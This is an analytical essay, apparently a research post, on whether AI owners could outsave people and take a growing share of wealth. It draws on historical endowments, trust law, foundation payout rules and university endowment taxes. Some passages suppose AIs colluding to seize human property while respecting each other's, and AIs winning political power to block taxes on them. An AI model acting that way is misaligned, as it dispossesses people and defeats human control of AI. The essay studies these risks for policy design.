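Zvi thinks AIs might well agree to take human property while respecting each other's, because societies have often done this to wealthy groups with little power. Edward I expelled England's Jews in 1290 and seized their houses, and Henry VIII took the monasteries' land in the 1530s. Other English landowners kept their estates both times. Owners can evidently feel safe while another group loses its property, if the two groups are distinct enough. This is the most serious weakness in Assadi's argument, although AIs that expected to become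 obsolete would have more reason to worry than those landowners did.

### Would governments still protect human owners?

Property also depends on whoever enforces it. Kulveit points out that owning something often means having an entry in a database, which the state backs with force. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, he listed several reasons people control states today: they do the state's thinking, serve in its army and police, vote, and could revolt. He expects these to weaken at about the same time as demand for human labour. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that AI which replaces labour gives societies less incentive to care about people and entrenches those who already have power. People could therefore lose their property to a human ruler with a robot army as well as to AIs.

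Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive. They argue that people can have power because they are needed for production or because they can destroy things, and that AI may spread the second kind of power, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. A society could deliberately ensure that ordinary people keep enough of this power to demand a say in its laws. They compare this to exercise, which people once got from physical work and now have to go to the gym for.

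Kulveit doubted that the threat of biological weapons would protect people's property, because these weapons endanger people much more than machines. A government that feared the weapons would also have a reason to keep its population small or closely watched. His objection seems right, since the weapons would mainly kill other people whose property the threat was meant to protect.

Retired people are a more encouraging example, because they keep their savings and pensions without working. They can do so partly because they vote and partly because workers expect to retire too. AIs would not expect to become human, so people would have to rely mostly on their votes. Votes would protect them only as long as elected governments controlled the army, the police and the property records, including any parts that AIs ran. People could more easily secure that control now, while governments still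 need their work and taxes.

### What a limit on AI saving would prevent

Suppose people and AIs start with $100 billion each, and a law stops AIs from saving more than 70% of their income, the same fraction that people save. The table shows the situation after 20 years. The normal return is 5%, and in the last two rows AIs save 70% even without the law.

| What goes wrong | Human wealth | Human share without the limit | Human share with the limit |
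|---|---|---|---|
| AIs save 99% | $201 billion | 43% | 50% |
| People earn only 3% | $152 billion | 43% | 43% |
| AIs seize a quarter of human wealth in year 20 | $151 billion | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The limit solves only the first problem. In the second case, a stricter limit of 42% would bring the human share back to half by making AI wealth grow as slowly as human wealth. But people would still have only $152 billion. To become richer, they would need better investments or lower fees.

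A limit on saving could also miss much of the wealth that AIs gained from new kinds of capital. If an AI founded a company and the AI's shares rose in value from $1 million to $1 billion, it could spend every dollar it was paid and still have $1 billion in shares. To cover this gain, the limit would have to count the rise in the shares' value as income.

A limit on AI wealth could make confiscation of people's property more or less likely. AIs with less capital might be less able to overpower people, but on Assadi's argument they would also have less to lose if property stopped being secure. A limit that left them with substantial wealth would preserve most of their incentive to keep property secure. It would not help if the government no longer cared to protect human owners, and such a government would have little reason to enforce the limit.

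## Why have patient owners not taken over already?

Suppose a monastery owned a millionth of the world's wealth in the year 1000, and its wealth grew two percentage points a year faster than everybody else's. By about 1690 it would have owned half the world's wealth. No monastery came close, although monasteries had no natural lifespan and no heirs to squander their property. Whatever held them back might also hold back an AI owner.

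### Land in the dead hand

Medieval English lords disliked gifts of land to the Church because they profited when a tenant died, and a monastery never died. An heir paid the lord to take over the land. If the heir was a child, the lord managed the land himself, and if there was no heir, it came back to him. He lost this income for good when a tenant gave the land to a monastery, so his objection had little to do with saving. Lawyers called the Church's ownership of such land mortmain, from the French for "dead hand".

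A statute of 1279 forbade transfers of land to religious bodies and let the lord seize any land transferred anyway. Another, in 1290, made land easier to sell but kept this ban. Kings soon began selling exemptions, so in practice the ban worked like a licence fee. Donors also avoided it by giving land to friends, who held the title and passed the income to the monks. Parliament didn't forbid this until 1391. Bayern's company without members separates title from control in a similar way.

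In the Domesday survey of 1086, the Church held about a quarter of England's land by value. The historian R. H. Tawney estimated that monasteries alone held about a third of the land in the 1530s, though other historians put their share lower. Both figures are rough, but the Church had clearly not taken over in the 450 years between them. Licensing slowed gifts of land to the Church. More importantly, monasteries got most of their land from donors and spent most of their income on food, buildings, servants and prayers, so they did not outsave other owners even though they could last indefinitely.

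Between 1536 and 1541, Henry VIII's government closed the monasteries, took their land and quickly sold much of it to pay for wars. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2021), in *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, point out that nobody could buy this land before the closures, and find that the affected parishes later had more productive farms and more industry. The sales also made the seizure hard to reverse. When Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s, the buyers kept the land.

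### Endowments that rulers hesitated to touch

Owners that never die did better in the Middle East. A waqf is an Islamic endowment whose founder permanently dedicates property, originally land or buildings, to a particular service. One in Jerusalem, founded in 1552, owned 26 villages and used their income to run a huge soup kitchen. *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (Kuran, 2001) reports that waqfs owned three quarters of Turkey's arable land in 1923, half of Algeria's farmland in the mid-19th century and a third of Tunisia's in 1883. In the 1920s, they held about an eighth of the cultivated land in Egypt and about a seventh in Iran. Some of these estimates rest on debatable assumptions, but scholars agree on the orders of magnitude.

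Many founders wanted to protect their wealth from the ruler. Sultans regularly confiscated private property, but seizing a waqf looked impious. A founder could also appoint himself manager and draw a large salary, or name his own family as the main beneficiaries. In the two and a half centuries before the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, six of its rulers tried to confiscate major waqfs and largely failed. In the 1470s the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II turned hundreds of waqf villages into state property, but his son gave them back.

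Waqfs (Islamic endowments) grew mainly because people kept donating land to them and the land rarely left. If founders dedicated 0.3% of the remaining private land every year and none ever left, waqfs would own half of the original private land after about 230 years without reinvesting anything. AI-run foundations could grow the same way if people left their fortunes to them, even if the foundations spent all their income.

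The protection eventually failed. A waqf's manager had to follow the founder's instructions exactly, which suited a slow-changing economy but not an industrial one. Managers and judges often found ways around the rules, and Kuran argues that waqfs lost their legitimacy as a result without becoming flexible enough. Kuran (2013) adds that managers needed a court's permission to depart from the rules, which encouraged corruption. By the 19th century waqfs seemed so inefficient that modernising governments could nationalise many of their properties. Greece had already expropriated waqf land covering about a third of the country soon after independence.

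### Thellusson, Franklin and Holdeen

A few rich men tried to reinvest nearly everything. Peter Thellusson, a London financier who died in 1797, left about £600,000 in a trust that was to accumulate all its income until the last of nine living male descendants had died. The money would then go mainly to his oldest living male descendant. *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income* (Sitkoff, 2005) cites one estimate that the fortune would eventually reach between £19 million and £38.4 million. The family sued, and its lawyers accused Thellusson of "posthumous avarice", but the courts upheld the will.

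Parliament responded with the Accumulations Act of 1800. It allowed a trust to accumulate income only during its founder's life, for 21 years after the founder's death, or while certain heirs were children. The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own trust, which ended in 1856 with less than £1 million. At a 5% return it would have had about £10.7 million. Court supervision, fees and cautious investments accounted for most of the difference. Plans like this also encourage expensive lawsuits, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship.

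Benjamin Franklin had a more modest plan. When he died in 1790, he left Boston and Philadelphia £1,000 each (about $4,444) to lend to young married tradesmen at 5%. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?* quotes his projection that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and reinvest the rest, which would grow to about £4 million after another century. The table shows roughly what happened.

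| Fund | Period | Start | End | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thellusson | 1797–1856 | £600,000 | under £1 million | under 0.9% |
| Franklin, Boston | first century | $4,444 | $391,000 | 4.6% |
| Franklin, Boston | second century | about $93,000 | about $4.5 million | 4.0% |
| Franklin, Philadelphia | 1790–1907 | $4,444 | $172,350 | 3.2% |
| Franklin, Philadelphia | 1907–1990 | $39,274 | about $2 million | 4.8% |

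The third row assumes that Boston kept the fraction Franklin intended. The final sums come from Billy Penn (2023), a Philadelphia news site. Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, compares a combined total of $6.5 million with the $36 million Franklin had forecast.

*The Tale of Two Trusts* (Carosa, 2017) quotes a Boston banker who credited the lead of his city's fund over Philadelphia's to "keeping the politicians out". That can explain only part of the lead, since Philadelphia's fund seems to have earned more in the 20th century.

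Even with perfect management, Franklin's funds would not have owned a growing share of the economy. His borrowers paid 5%, while the American economy grew by slightly more than 5% a year in dollar terms over those two centuries, as the population rose more than 60-fold. A fund that earned 5% for 200 years and spent nothing would have ended with about $77 million. At 8%, roughly the long-run return on American shares, it would have ended with about $21.5 billion.

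Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, wanted governments to live off investments instead of taxes. Between 1945 and 1955 he set up five trusts, meant to last 500 to 1,000 years, for the state of Pennsylvania. The first was to pay a church association one five-hundredth of its income after a year, two five-hundredths after two years and so on, and reinvest the rest until 2444. At a steady 5% return, each dollar would have become about $214,000. A thousand-year trust on the same pattern would have turned each dollar into about $47 billion.

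In *Trust of Holdeen* (1979), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld a ruling against the trusts, which by one estimate held more than $12 million at the time. The court had already rejected a 400-year accumulation in 1964, on the ground that a charity may save up income only for a reasonable time. In 1979 it agreed that Holdeen's instructions to accumulate had been void from the start, and all the accumulated income went to the church association. Even the trustees no longer argued for the full terms. The case does not show what return the trusts earned, because the court had no record of how much Holdeen put in.

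Sitkoff concludes from such cases that the fear of accumulation was misplaced, because a trust can concentrate wealth only if its investments beat all others. But a trust that earned the same return as everyone else and reinvested all of it would still outgrow families who spent most of theirs. He is more convincing about costs. In 2004 one Chicago trust company charged $28,500 a year to manage $3 million, which would be nearly a fifth of the income at a 5% return.

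### A rule that counts human lives

The older legal limit on such plans is the rule against perpetuities, which English judges developed from 1682 onwards. A person who ties up property for the future must ensure that everyone with a claim to it will be known within 21 years of the death of somebody already alive. The rule lets people provide for relatives they know and for the next generation until it grows up. It was meant to keep property on the market and to stop the dead from controlling it in circumstances they could not foresee.

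The Michigan lumber baron Wellington Burt, who died in 1919, delayed the main distribution of his fortune for nearly as long as the rule allowed, until 21 years after the death of the last surviving grandchild born in his lifetime. His descendants had to wait until 2011, when they shared roughly $100 million, not much more than some estimates of the fortune he left. In *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, the writer Gwern counts Burt's trust among the failures of long-term investing.

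Many American states have since weakened or dropped the rule against perpetuities. Schanzenbach (2005) traces this to a federal tax reform of 1986 in *Perpetuities or Taxes*. The reform taxed transfers that skip a generation but exempted the first million dollars or so, and money placed in a trust under the exemption could avoid transfer taxes for as long as the trust lasted. States that allowed endless trusts could therefore attract money from other states. Sitkoff estimates that about $100 billion had moved to them by 2003. Only states that did not tax the income of trusts from other states gained any money.

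Gislason's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota*, from a Minnesota law firm, says that the state has allowed 500-year trusts since August 2025 and that more than 30 other states already allowed trusts to last over 90 years. South Dakota has no limit. Some of these laws may be open to challenge. Horowitz and Sitkoff found bans on perpetuities in nine state constitutions, including those of five states whose statutes permit perpetual trusts, according to The Faculty Lounge's *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts* (2014).

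England has moved the same way. A 2009 act extended the perpetuity period to 125 years and removed the limit on accumulation for most new private trusts. It kept a limit for charities, usually 21 years.

### The resource nobody could own

Christiano (2014) argues in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* that patient owners have not taken over mainly because they could not control one resource, the next generation of people. Children grow up with values of their own. Owners also die and must rely on managers who do not quite share their aims, and governments tax or confiscate large fortunes. Most income goes to workers, so somebody with 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of the world's income.

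But wages alone would not have stopped a determined saver. Suppose capital earns 5% and receives 30% of all income, and the world saves a tenth of its income. Total capital then grows by about 1.7% a year, while the capital of a small owner who reinvests everything grows by 5%. To keep up, the world would have to save 30% of its income. Wages slowed patient owners down, but the heirs, managers and kings must also have done much to hold them back.

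Machines could remove most of these obstacles. Christiano expects that owners will eventually be able to choose their machines' values, so someone who owned 1% of all machines could ensure that 1% of the next generation had the same aims. The owner would also collect what the machines earned. Existing owners could capture windfalls too, because they could own the machines that look for lucky opportunities. This is an answer to Beren, who expects newcomers to capture much of the value that existing owners miss.

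The answer works only if machines remain property. If AIs owned themselves and kept their wages, people with capital would again have a workforce whose income and values they did not control. AI owners might avoid this obstacle, because they could still build and own other machines unless the law gave those machines the same rights.

### What would still stop an AI owner?

Trammell and Patel expect that after full automation, only spending sprees by heirs will limit old family fortunes, and that a family that spent its fortune could almost never rebuild it. An AI owner would not face this limit, because it would have no heirs unless a later model took over its property.

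An AI could also easily avoid low returns. It would not have to lend to tradesmen at 5%, and it could hold a broad range of shares without paying a trust company to pick them.

The historical evidence on managers is mixed. In Yenawine's account, managers in both Boston and Philadelphia failed to keep lending Franklin's money to tradesmen as he had wished. Boston's managers gave up on the loans and bought shares, which defeated his purpose but probably increased his capital, and Boston ended up with the larger fund. Waqf managers had much less freedom to adapt, and their endowments suffered for it. An AI that couldn't revise its original instructions could have the same trouble, while one that could revise them might stop trying to accumulate capital. Christiano thinks a single machine manager, or copies of it, might persist indefinitely once technology is stable. Until then, even a faithful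 manager would become obsolete.

Organisations also fail for many other reasons. In a comment on *A Rational Altruist Punch in the Stomach*, Gwern cites an estimate that 99% of businesses and organisations disappear within a century. That is a loss of about 4.5% a year, more than the four-point growth advantage that an AI with a discount rate of 1% had over people with a rate of 5%. But a failed company's assets usually pass to its creditors or shareholders, and if those were other AIs, the human share would not rise. The estimate also covers organisations in general, few of which were designed to last.

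Seizure could stop an AI, as it stopped the monasteries, but it would have to be frequent or nearly complete. To cancel a four-point advantage, a government would have to take 86% of the AI's wealth every 50 years, or 98% every century. A steady tax could do the same with less disruption. Either would need a government willing to act, and Christiano thinks AIs might win enough political representation to prevent it. Computing hardware would also be harder to seize than immovable land was, because an owner can replace hardware abroad within a few years.

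The rule against perpetuities would barely constrain an AI owner, even where it is still law. It limits how long people can postpone deciding who gets their property, but not how long an owner that never dies can keep it, which is why it never stopped companies from accumulating wealth. The period it allows for trusts traditionally ends 21 years after the death of the last person whose life is used to measure it. If a court ever counted an AI in a trust as one of those lives, the 21 years might never begin.

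Mortmain law is a closer precedent because it applied specifically to owners that never die, and stopped them from acquiring land without permission. A modern version could require AI owners to get a licence before buying certain assets. Mortmain law would have stopped few gifts, though, if medieval donors could have registered their land in another kingdom. American states do compete for trusts in this way. Delaware has abolished its rule against accumulations and is now considering a law for companies that AIs manage.

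## What do payout rules and taxes do to foundations and university endowments?

Private foundations and university endowments are today's closest equivalent of medieval monasteries, because they can last forever and nobody owns them. American law slows their growth, though it doesn't stop them from acquiring property the way mortmain law stopped the Church. A private foundation has to give away or spend about 5% of its assets every year, and the richest private universities pay a tax on their investment income.

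A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company and makes grants to other charities. The United States has about 125,000 of them, which gave away more than $105 billion in 2022, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Private Foundations and the 5 Percent Payout Rule*. The Roundtable speaks for donors and opposes stricter rules.

### How the 5% rule works

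The U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 4942* (2015) sets the payout rate for foundations at 5%, which is still the rate today. A foundation can exclude anything it uses directly for its charitable purpose, such as its offices or paintings on public display. Under the regulation in Tax Notes' *Computation of undistributed income*, it can usually also exclude 1.5% of its investments as cash for expenses. A foundation with $100 million in investments that earn 7% would then usually owe 5% of $98.5 million, or $4,925,000.

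The foundation then subtracts its tax on investment income, which the U.S. Code's *Excise tax based on investment income* sets at 1.39%. If the whole $7 million return is taxable, the tax is $97,300, and the foundation has until the end of the following year to pay out the remaining $4.83 million. The tax is often lower, because a rise in share prices isn't taxable until the foundation sells the shares. (Philanthropy Roundtable's own worked example adds the tax instead of subtracting it, and so slightly overstates the requirement.)

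Grants to charities, reasonable administrative expenses and purchases of assets for charitable use all count towards the payout. Grants to organisations the foundation controls, or to other private foundations, generally count only if the recipient passes the money on by the end of the next year. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation can also set money aside for a major project for up to 60 months, and if it pays out more than required in one year, it can use the excess to meet the requirement in the next five.

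A foundation that pays out too little owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall for each year the shortfall remains. If it still hasn't paid out the missing amount within 90 days of a notice from the tax agency, it owes another 100% of the shortfall. A foundation with $10 million that gave away nothing would be $500,000 short. It would owe $150,000 at first and then $500,000 more, which together exceed the amount it was required to give away.

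### Where the 5% came from

In 1965 the Treasury reported that some foundations were accumulating income while doing little for charity. It recommended that they pay out all their income within a year, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *From Populist Crusade to Comprehensive Regulation*. Congress adopted a payout requirement in 1969.

*Distribution Requirements for Foundations*, a Treasury paper (Steuerle 1976), describes how Congress chose the payout rate. The administration proposed 5% and the House agreed, but Senator Percy persuaded the Senate to make it 6%. Some of his supporters thought 6% was what a typical foundation earned. Others did not want foundations to last forever, and an earlier attempt to limit their lifespan had failed.

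The 1969 rule was stricter than today's in two other ways. A foundation had to pay out its actual income if that was more than the minimum, and the minimum moved with market interest rates. The minimum for new foundations fell to 5.25% in 1973, and by 1976 it was 6.75% for all foundations.

Foundations did badly in the 1970s, when share prices fell and inflation rose. Philanthropy Roundtable cites a 1974 report that almost 5,000 of them, about 15%, had closed since the law passed. It blames the payout requirement, though the same law added many other restrictions. Congress fixed the rate at 5% in 1976 and dropped the rule about actual income in 1981, according to the statute's history notes on CustomsMobile.

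Steuerle had recommended dropping the income rule because it penalised cautious investors. Bonds pay most of their return as interest, which counted as income, while a share's gain in price did not count until the owner sold it. He also wanted to keep adjusting the minimum, but tie it to a typical foundation's long-term investment return after inflation. Congress dropped the adjustment. Under the 1969 formula, the minimum would automatically rise to 24% if interest rates rose to four times their 1969 level.

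### How fast a foundation can grow

If a foundation receives no new gifts, its assets grow at a yearly rate of

g = r − p − τr

where r is the return, p is the payout as a fraction of assets, and τ is the tax rate on investment income. A foundation that pays out a full 5% and the 1.39% tax on top grows by about 1.9% a year at a 7% return and 24.6% at a 30% return. One that pays only the legal minimum grows slightly faster, by 2% and 25%, because the tax counts towards its 5%. For such a foundation the tax reduces the grants and leaves growth unchanged.

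Trammell and Patel argue that a 5% minimum payout will be "close to meaningless" at the high returns they expect after full automation. The formula supports this for the foundation's own growth. Under the rule, a foundation earning a 5% return can save none of its income, but it can save 83% at a 30% return and 95% at a 100% return.

The effect on other owners' shares depends on how much those owners spend. In the table, foundations start with 1% of all wealth and pay out 5% of their assets, and people save 70% of their income, as in the earlier examples. In the last column, foundations face no payout rule and save 99% of their income.

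| Return | Growth of foundations | Growth of people's wealth | Years until foundations own half | Years without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 3.5% | Never | 317 |
| 7% | 2% | 4.9% | Never | 226 |
| 30% | 25% | 21% | 115 | 53 |
| 100% | 95% | 70% | 18 | 16 |

At ordinary returns, the 5% payout rule makes foundations' share of wealth shrink. Above a return of about 17%, the rule no longer protects people's share, because 5% of assets is then less than the 30% of income that people spend. At a 30% return, the rule still more than doubles the time foundations take to reach a given share of wealth, but at 100% it hardly matters.

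The result is different if people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth, as owners with logarithmic utility do. A foundation that pays out 5% a year grows at the same rate as such an owner with a 5% discount rate. If people had that discount rate, foundations would keep the same share of wealth at any return, even 100%. Trammell and Patel's remark is therefore right only if people spend a much larger fraction of their wealth when returns are very high. They may well do so, but nobody has seen how people behave when investments earn 30% every year.

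High returns also weaken the rule because foundations can delay payment. The payout depends on the average value of the assets in one year, but the foundation has until the end of the next year to pay it. By then a fast-growing foundation is much bigger. If it always waits until the deadline, it pays about 4.8% of its assets at the time with a 7% return, 3.5% with a 30% return and 1.8% with a 100% return.

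### Canada, Germany and Sweden

Canada has a similar rule, called the disbursement quota. Philanthropy Roundtable reports that it began at 5% in the 1970s and fell to 4.5% in the 1980s and 3.5% in 2004. Since 2023 charities have had to spend 3.5% of their first C$1 million of investments and 5% of anything above that, so a foundation with C$10 million has to spend C$485,000. Unlike the American rule, Canada's does not count administrative costs toward the required spending.

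Germany lets a foundation keep up to a third of its net investment income and requires it to spend the rest on its purpose, but sets no minimum as a fraction of assets. Sweden requires foundations to spend 80% of their net income, averaged over five years. Neither country counts rising share prices as income under these rules. The Ford Foundation, one of the largest in America, paid out an average of 5.8% of its assets between 2019 and 2021. Philanthropy Roundtable calculated that Germany's rule would have required only about half a percent, because Ford's dividends and interest were small compared with its assets.

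The one advantage of an income rule is that it keeps up with the return. Whether this helps depends on the form the return takes. The table shows how fast a large foundation could grow at a 30% return, ignoring taxes and the averaging of income over several years.

| Country | Required payout | Growth if the return is all price gains | Growth if the return is all dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5% of assets | 25% | 25% |
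| Canada | almost 5% of assets | 25% | 25% |
| Germany | two thirds of income | 30% | 10% |
| Sweden | 80% of income | 30% | 6% |

A foundation that wanted to grow under the German or Swedish rule would buy shares in companies that reinvest their profits and pay no dividends. The American rule of 1969 limited this strategy by requiring a foundation to pay out its income or a percentage of its assets, whichever was higher.

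### The tax on university endowments

Universities have no payout requirement, and until 2017 they paid no federal tax on their endowments' income. A law passed that year taxed that income at 1.4% for private universities with at least 500 tuition-paying students and $500,000 in assets per student. In 2023, 56 universities paid a total of $381 million, according to Cetera Investors' *Wealthy Colleges Face Expanded Endowment Tax*.

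In July 2025 Congress raised the tax for the richest universities. The U.S. Code's *Excise Tax Based on Investment Income of Private Colleges and Universities* now has three rates, which apply to tax years beginning after 31 December 2025. Most universities start their financial year in July, so the rates have applied to them since July 2026.

| Endowment per student | Tax rate on investment income | Cost as a share of assets at a 7% return | At a 30% return |
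|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 to $750,000 | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Over $750,000, up to $2 million | 4% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Over $2 million | 8% | 0.6% | 2.4% |

The House originally wanted a top rate of 21% (Tax Policy Center, *Congress Has Increased the Tax on College and University Endowments*, 2025). The tax takes the same share of income at any return, while the 5% payout takes a smaller share as returns rise. But even the 8% rate is too low to slow growth much. If a university spent 5% of its endowment a year and paid the 8% tax, the endowment would grow by 1.4% a year at a 7% return and 22.6% at a 30% return. With a 21% tax, it would grow by 0.5% and 18.7%.

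The 2025 law also raised the minimum number of tuition-paying students from 500 to 3,000, so fewer universities have to pay. Cetera Investors expected 15 to pay in 2026, ten of them at 4% or 8%. Princeton, Yale, Stanford, Harvard and MIT all had more than $2 million per student in the 2024 financial year, according to Wikipedia's *Endowment tax*. State universities are exempt. The Civitas Institute reports that an attempt to exempt religious colleges and those without federal funding failed in the Senate. Notre Dame therefore has to pay, but Hillsdale College in Michigan is exempt because it has too few students.

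Each rate applies to a university's entire investment income, so crossing a threshold is expensive. Suppose a university has a $20.2 billion endowment and 10,000 students, which is $2.02 million per student. At a 7% return, it owes about $113 million. If it admits 100 more students, its endowment per student drops to exactly $2 million and its tax halves. A smaller university could escape the tax by giving so many full scholarships that fewer than 3,000 students pay tuition. The law requires the Treasury to write rules against restructuring an endowment to avoid the tax, but neither admitting more students nor giving more scholarships would do that.

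Universities' first response was to cut spending. In 2025, before the higher rates took effect, Yale estimated that the tax would cost it about $280 million in the first year, and it paused hiring and delayed building projects. Stanford cut $140 million from its budget and laid off more than 360 people, blaming the tax and lower federal research funding. If a university cuts its spending by as much as it pays in tax, its endowment grows as fast as before, and students and researchers bear the cost. The Tax Policy Center's *The Endowment Tax Serves No Clear Purpose* says about half of the money universities draw from their endowments supports financial aid. The Center also complains that Congress never clearly stated the tax's goals, which makes it hard to judge whether the tax works.

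The House also voted in May 2025 for a higher tax on private foundations. The rate would have risen to 2.78% for those with at least $50 million, 5% from $250 million and 10% from $5 billion. The Senate removed the increase, and foundations still pay 1.39%, according to Western CPE, which trains accountants. The higher tax might not have slowed their growth. A foundation with $10 billion and a 7% return would have paid $70 million in tax instead of about $10 million, but it could have subtracted the extra $60 million from its required payout. Charities would then have received $60 million less, unless the foundation chose to give more than the minimum.

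### Do foundations pay more than they have to?

The typical foundation pays out only slightly more than the minimum. Philanthropy Roundtable cites a study of over 12,000 foundations between 2006 and 2010 that found a median payout of 5.14%, and tax agency figures for 2018 with a median of 5.5%. The average, which Philanthropy Roundtable emphasises, is usually above 7%, but it includes foundations with no real endowment, which pass on most of what their donors give them each year. A study for the Council of Michigan Foundations found a median payout of at least 60% among these foundations and 5.3 to 5.7% among those with endowments, which are the ones that matter for accumulation.

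Foundations that want to last might have chosen to spend about 5% a year without any law, so the legal minimum may not be why that rate is the norm. The Roundtable cites studies of Michigan foundations' investments that found average returns of 5.1 to 5.3% a year after inflation, over periods starting in 1973. At those returns, spending 5% a year roughly preserves an endowment's value. Universities, which have no minimum, have typically spent 4 to 5% of their endowments a year recently. The rule probably raises payouts at some foundations that would otherwise spend less, and makes little difference to the rest.

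A typical old foundation has barely grown. It earns 5.3% a year after inflation and pays out 5%, so its assets grow by about 0.3% a year. The American economy grew by a little under 3% a year over the same period, so such a foundation would shrink by half relative to the economy in less than 30 years. Yet foundations' total giving has quadrupled after inflation over the past 25 years, growing by about 5.7% a year. Most of that growth must have come from new donations, as it did for waqfs.

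Steuerle gives a test for whether foundations as a group gain on everybody else. Their share of national wealth rises if

r + c > p + w

where c is new gifts as a fraction of foundations' assets and w is the growth rate of national wealth. With a return of 5.3%, a payout of 5% and growth of 3%, foundations need new gifts worth more than 2.7% of their assets each year. As they get bigger, a given flow of gifts becomes a smaller fraction of their assets, and their share eventually stops rising. If donors gave them 0.1% of national wealth every year, it would level off at about 3.7%.

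That ceiling disappears if the return exceeds payout and growth combined. At a 30% return, with people saving 70% of their income and foundations still small, payout and growth total 26%, so foundations' share would rise even without new gifts.

A single payout minimum also affects large and small owners differently if large ones earn more. Between 1980 and 2010, according to Piketty, the endowments of Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned 10.2% a year after inflation and fees, while American university endowments below $100 million earned 6.2%. If all of them had spent 5% a year, the three richest would have grown by 5.2% a year, or more than fourfold over 30 years, and the small ones by 1.2% a year, or about 40% in total. But in 2023 and 2024, small endowments did better than the largest ones because they held more listed shares and fewer private investments.

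### Getting around the minimum

Trammell and Patel say that foundations can largely circumvent the payout requirement. The best-known complaint is that overheads such as salaries and travel count as payouts. Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, points out that a family could therefore use its foundation to employ the children and hold meetings in Bermuda. Philanthropy Roundtable replies that overheads are only 10 to 15% of foundations' spending, and that family foundations spend less on them than others do. But its evidence comes mostly from big foundations. In one study it cites, which covers the 10,000 largest, overheads were a smaller share of giving at larger family foundations. This suggests that the share is higher at small ones, which worry Madoff most.

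Overheads don't help a foundation accumulate, though they may waste charitable money, because money spent on salaries leaves the foundation just as grants do. If overheads make up 15% of a 5% payout, charities get 4.25% of the foundation's assets instead of 5%, but the foundation grows at the same rate.

Donor-advised funds are a better way to accumulate because they have no legal minimum payout. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, which legally owns the money but normally follows the donor's advice about investments and grants. A foundation can meet its own payout requirement by giving to such an account. If a foundation with $100 million sent its whole 5% payout each year to an account that paid out nothing, and both earned 7%, after 30 years the foundation would have about $181 million and the account about $580 million. Before tax, their total is the same as if there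 had been no payout rule.

Few foundations do this. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, less than 3% of their grants in 2021 went to donor-advised funds, and the median fund paid out more than 11% of its assets a year. These figures describe donors who mostly want to give their money away, so they are weak evidence of what an owner determined to accumulate would do. A few such owners would be enough to build up a large share of wealth. Senators Angus King and Charles Grassley proposed in 2021 to stop counting grants to donor-advised funds towards the minimum, but Congress did not pass their bill.

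An ordinary grant can also move money from one perpetual owner to another. If a foundation gives $10 million to a university's endowment, the full amount counts toward the foundation's required payout, and the university never has to spend more than the income from it. Steuerle similarly says that payout rules limit how much foundations control but not how much charities own in total.

A foundation can also count the purchase of assets for direct charitable use toward its required payout, and then exclude those assets when it calculates later minimums. A foundation for scientific research could buy $5 million of computers for its own researchers, meet most or all of its requirement for the year, and still own the computers. An AI-run foundation that did its own research might be able to count much of what it most wanted to buy toward its payout.

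When prices rise quickly, out-of-date valuations also lower the payout a foundation has to make. Foundations have to value listed shares every month, but private companies only once a year, and they may use an independent appraisal of land or buildings for five years. If a building's value rose by 30% a year, it would be worth 3.7 times its appraised value after five years, and the 5% minimum payout on it would be only about 1.3% of its current value.

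### Should foundations spend sooner?

Critics of the 5% minimum point out that donors get a tax deduction when they set up a foundation, so the public loses revenue immediately, while charities may wait decades for most of the money. Chuck Collins and Helen Flannery of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, call foundations "wealth warehousing vehicles" and want to double the minimum to 10%. Others argue that today's needs are more urgent than future ones, or object to leaving so much money under the control of a few donors and trustees.

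Philanthropy Roundtable argues that a higher minimum payout would reduce giving in the long run. It simulates a foundation that starts with $1 million and earns only 1.7% a year after inflation. Under a 5% rule, the typical yearly payout falls from $50,000 to about $21,000 after 30 years. Under a 10% rule, the payout after 30 years is less than $9,000.

The comparison leaves out how much more the foundation would give at the start. Under the 10% rule, it would pay out $100,000 in the first year and keep paying more than under the 5% rule for about 13 years. If payouts fell smoothly between the Roundtable's figures, charities would receive about $1.1 million over the 30 years under the 10% rule and $1 million under the 5% rule. But the foundation would have only about $90,000 left at the end, instead of $420,000. So the simulation shows a tradeoff between earlier and later giving, but not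 that a higher minimum is worse.

High returns make the case for waiting to give look much stronger. A foundation that earned 30% a year could turn a $1 million grant into $13.8 million by postponing it for ten years. But if other people's wealth grew by 21% a year, the later grant would be only about twice as large relative to what everyone else owned. People who are poor today might also need it less by then, unless they had not shared in that growth.

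Waiting also keeps control of the money in the same hands. In 1975 a private commission on philanthropy recommended a flat 5% minimum payout, but some members disagreed because they saw nothing wrong with foundations slowly running out of money as long as people kept creating new foundations. That argument depends on a steady supply of new fortunes, which Trammell and Patel expect to end once existing owners own the machines that start new companies.

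## Which rules could cap, tax or redirect wealth held by AI entities?

A 5% payout rule makes foundations' share of wealth shrink at ordinary returns but would barely slow its growth at a 100% return. Lawmakers who wanted to limit AI wealth could choose from at least eight kinds of rule. Most were first used to restrain or help people, so they would have to be adapted for AI owners. The table shows how each would affect the share formula.

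| Rule | Effect on the share formula | Originally made for |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI ownership | Keeps AI wealth at zero | AIs |
| Ceiling on holdings | Stops AI wealth, or the AI share, at a limit | Robots and computing hardware |
| Spending minimum | Lowers the AI saving rate | Foundations and rich people |
| Tax on wealth or capital income | Slows the growth of AI wealth | Rich people, though one version is for AIs |
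| Consumption tax | Takes part of what AIs spend | Human consumers |
| Limited lifespan | Returns an entity's wealth to zero at intervals | Trusts and inherited fortunes |
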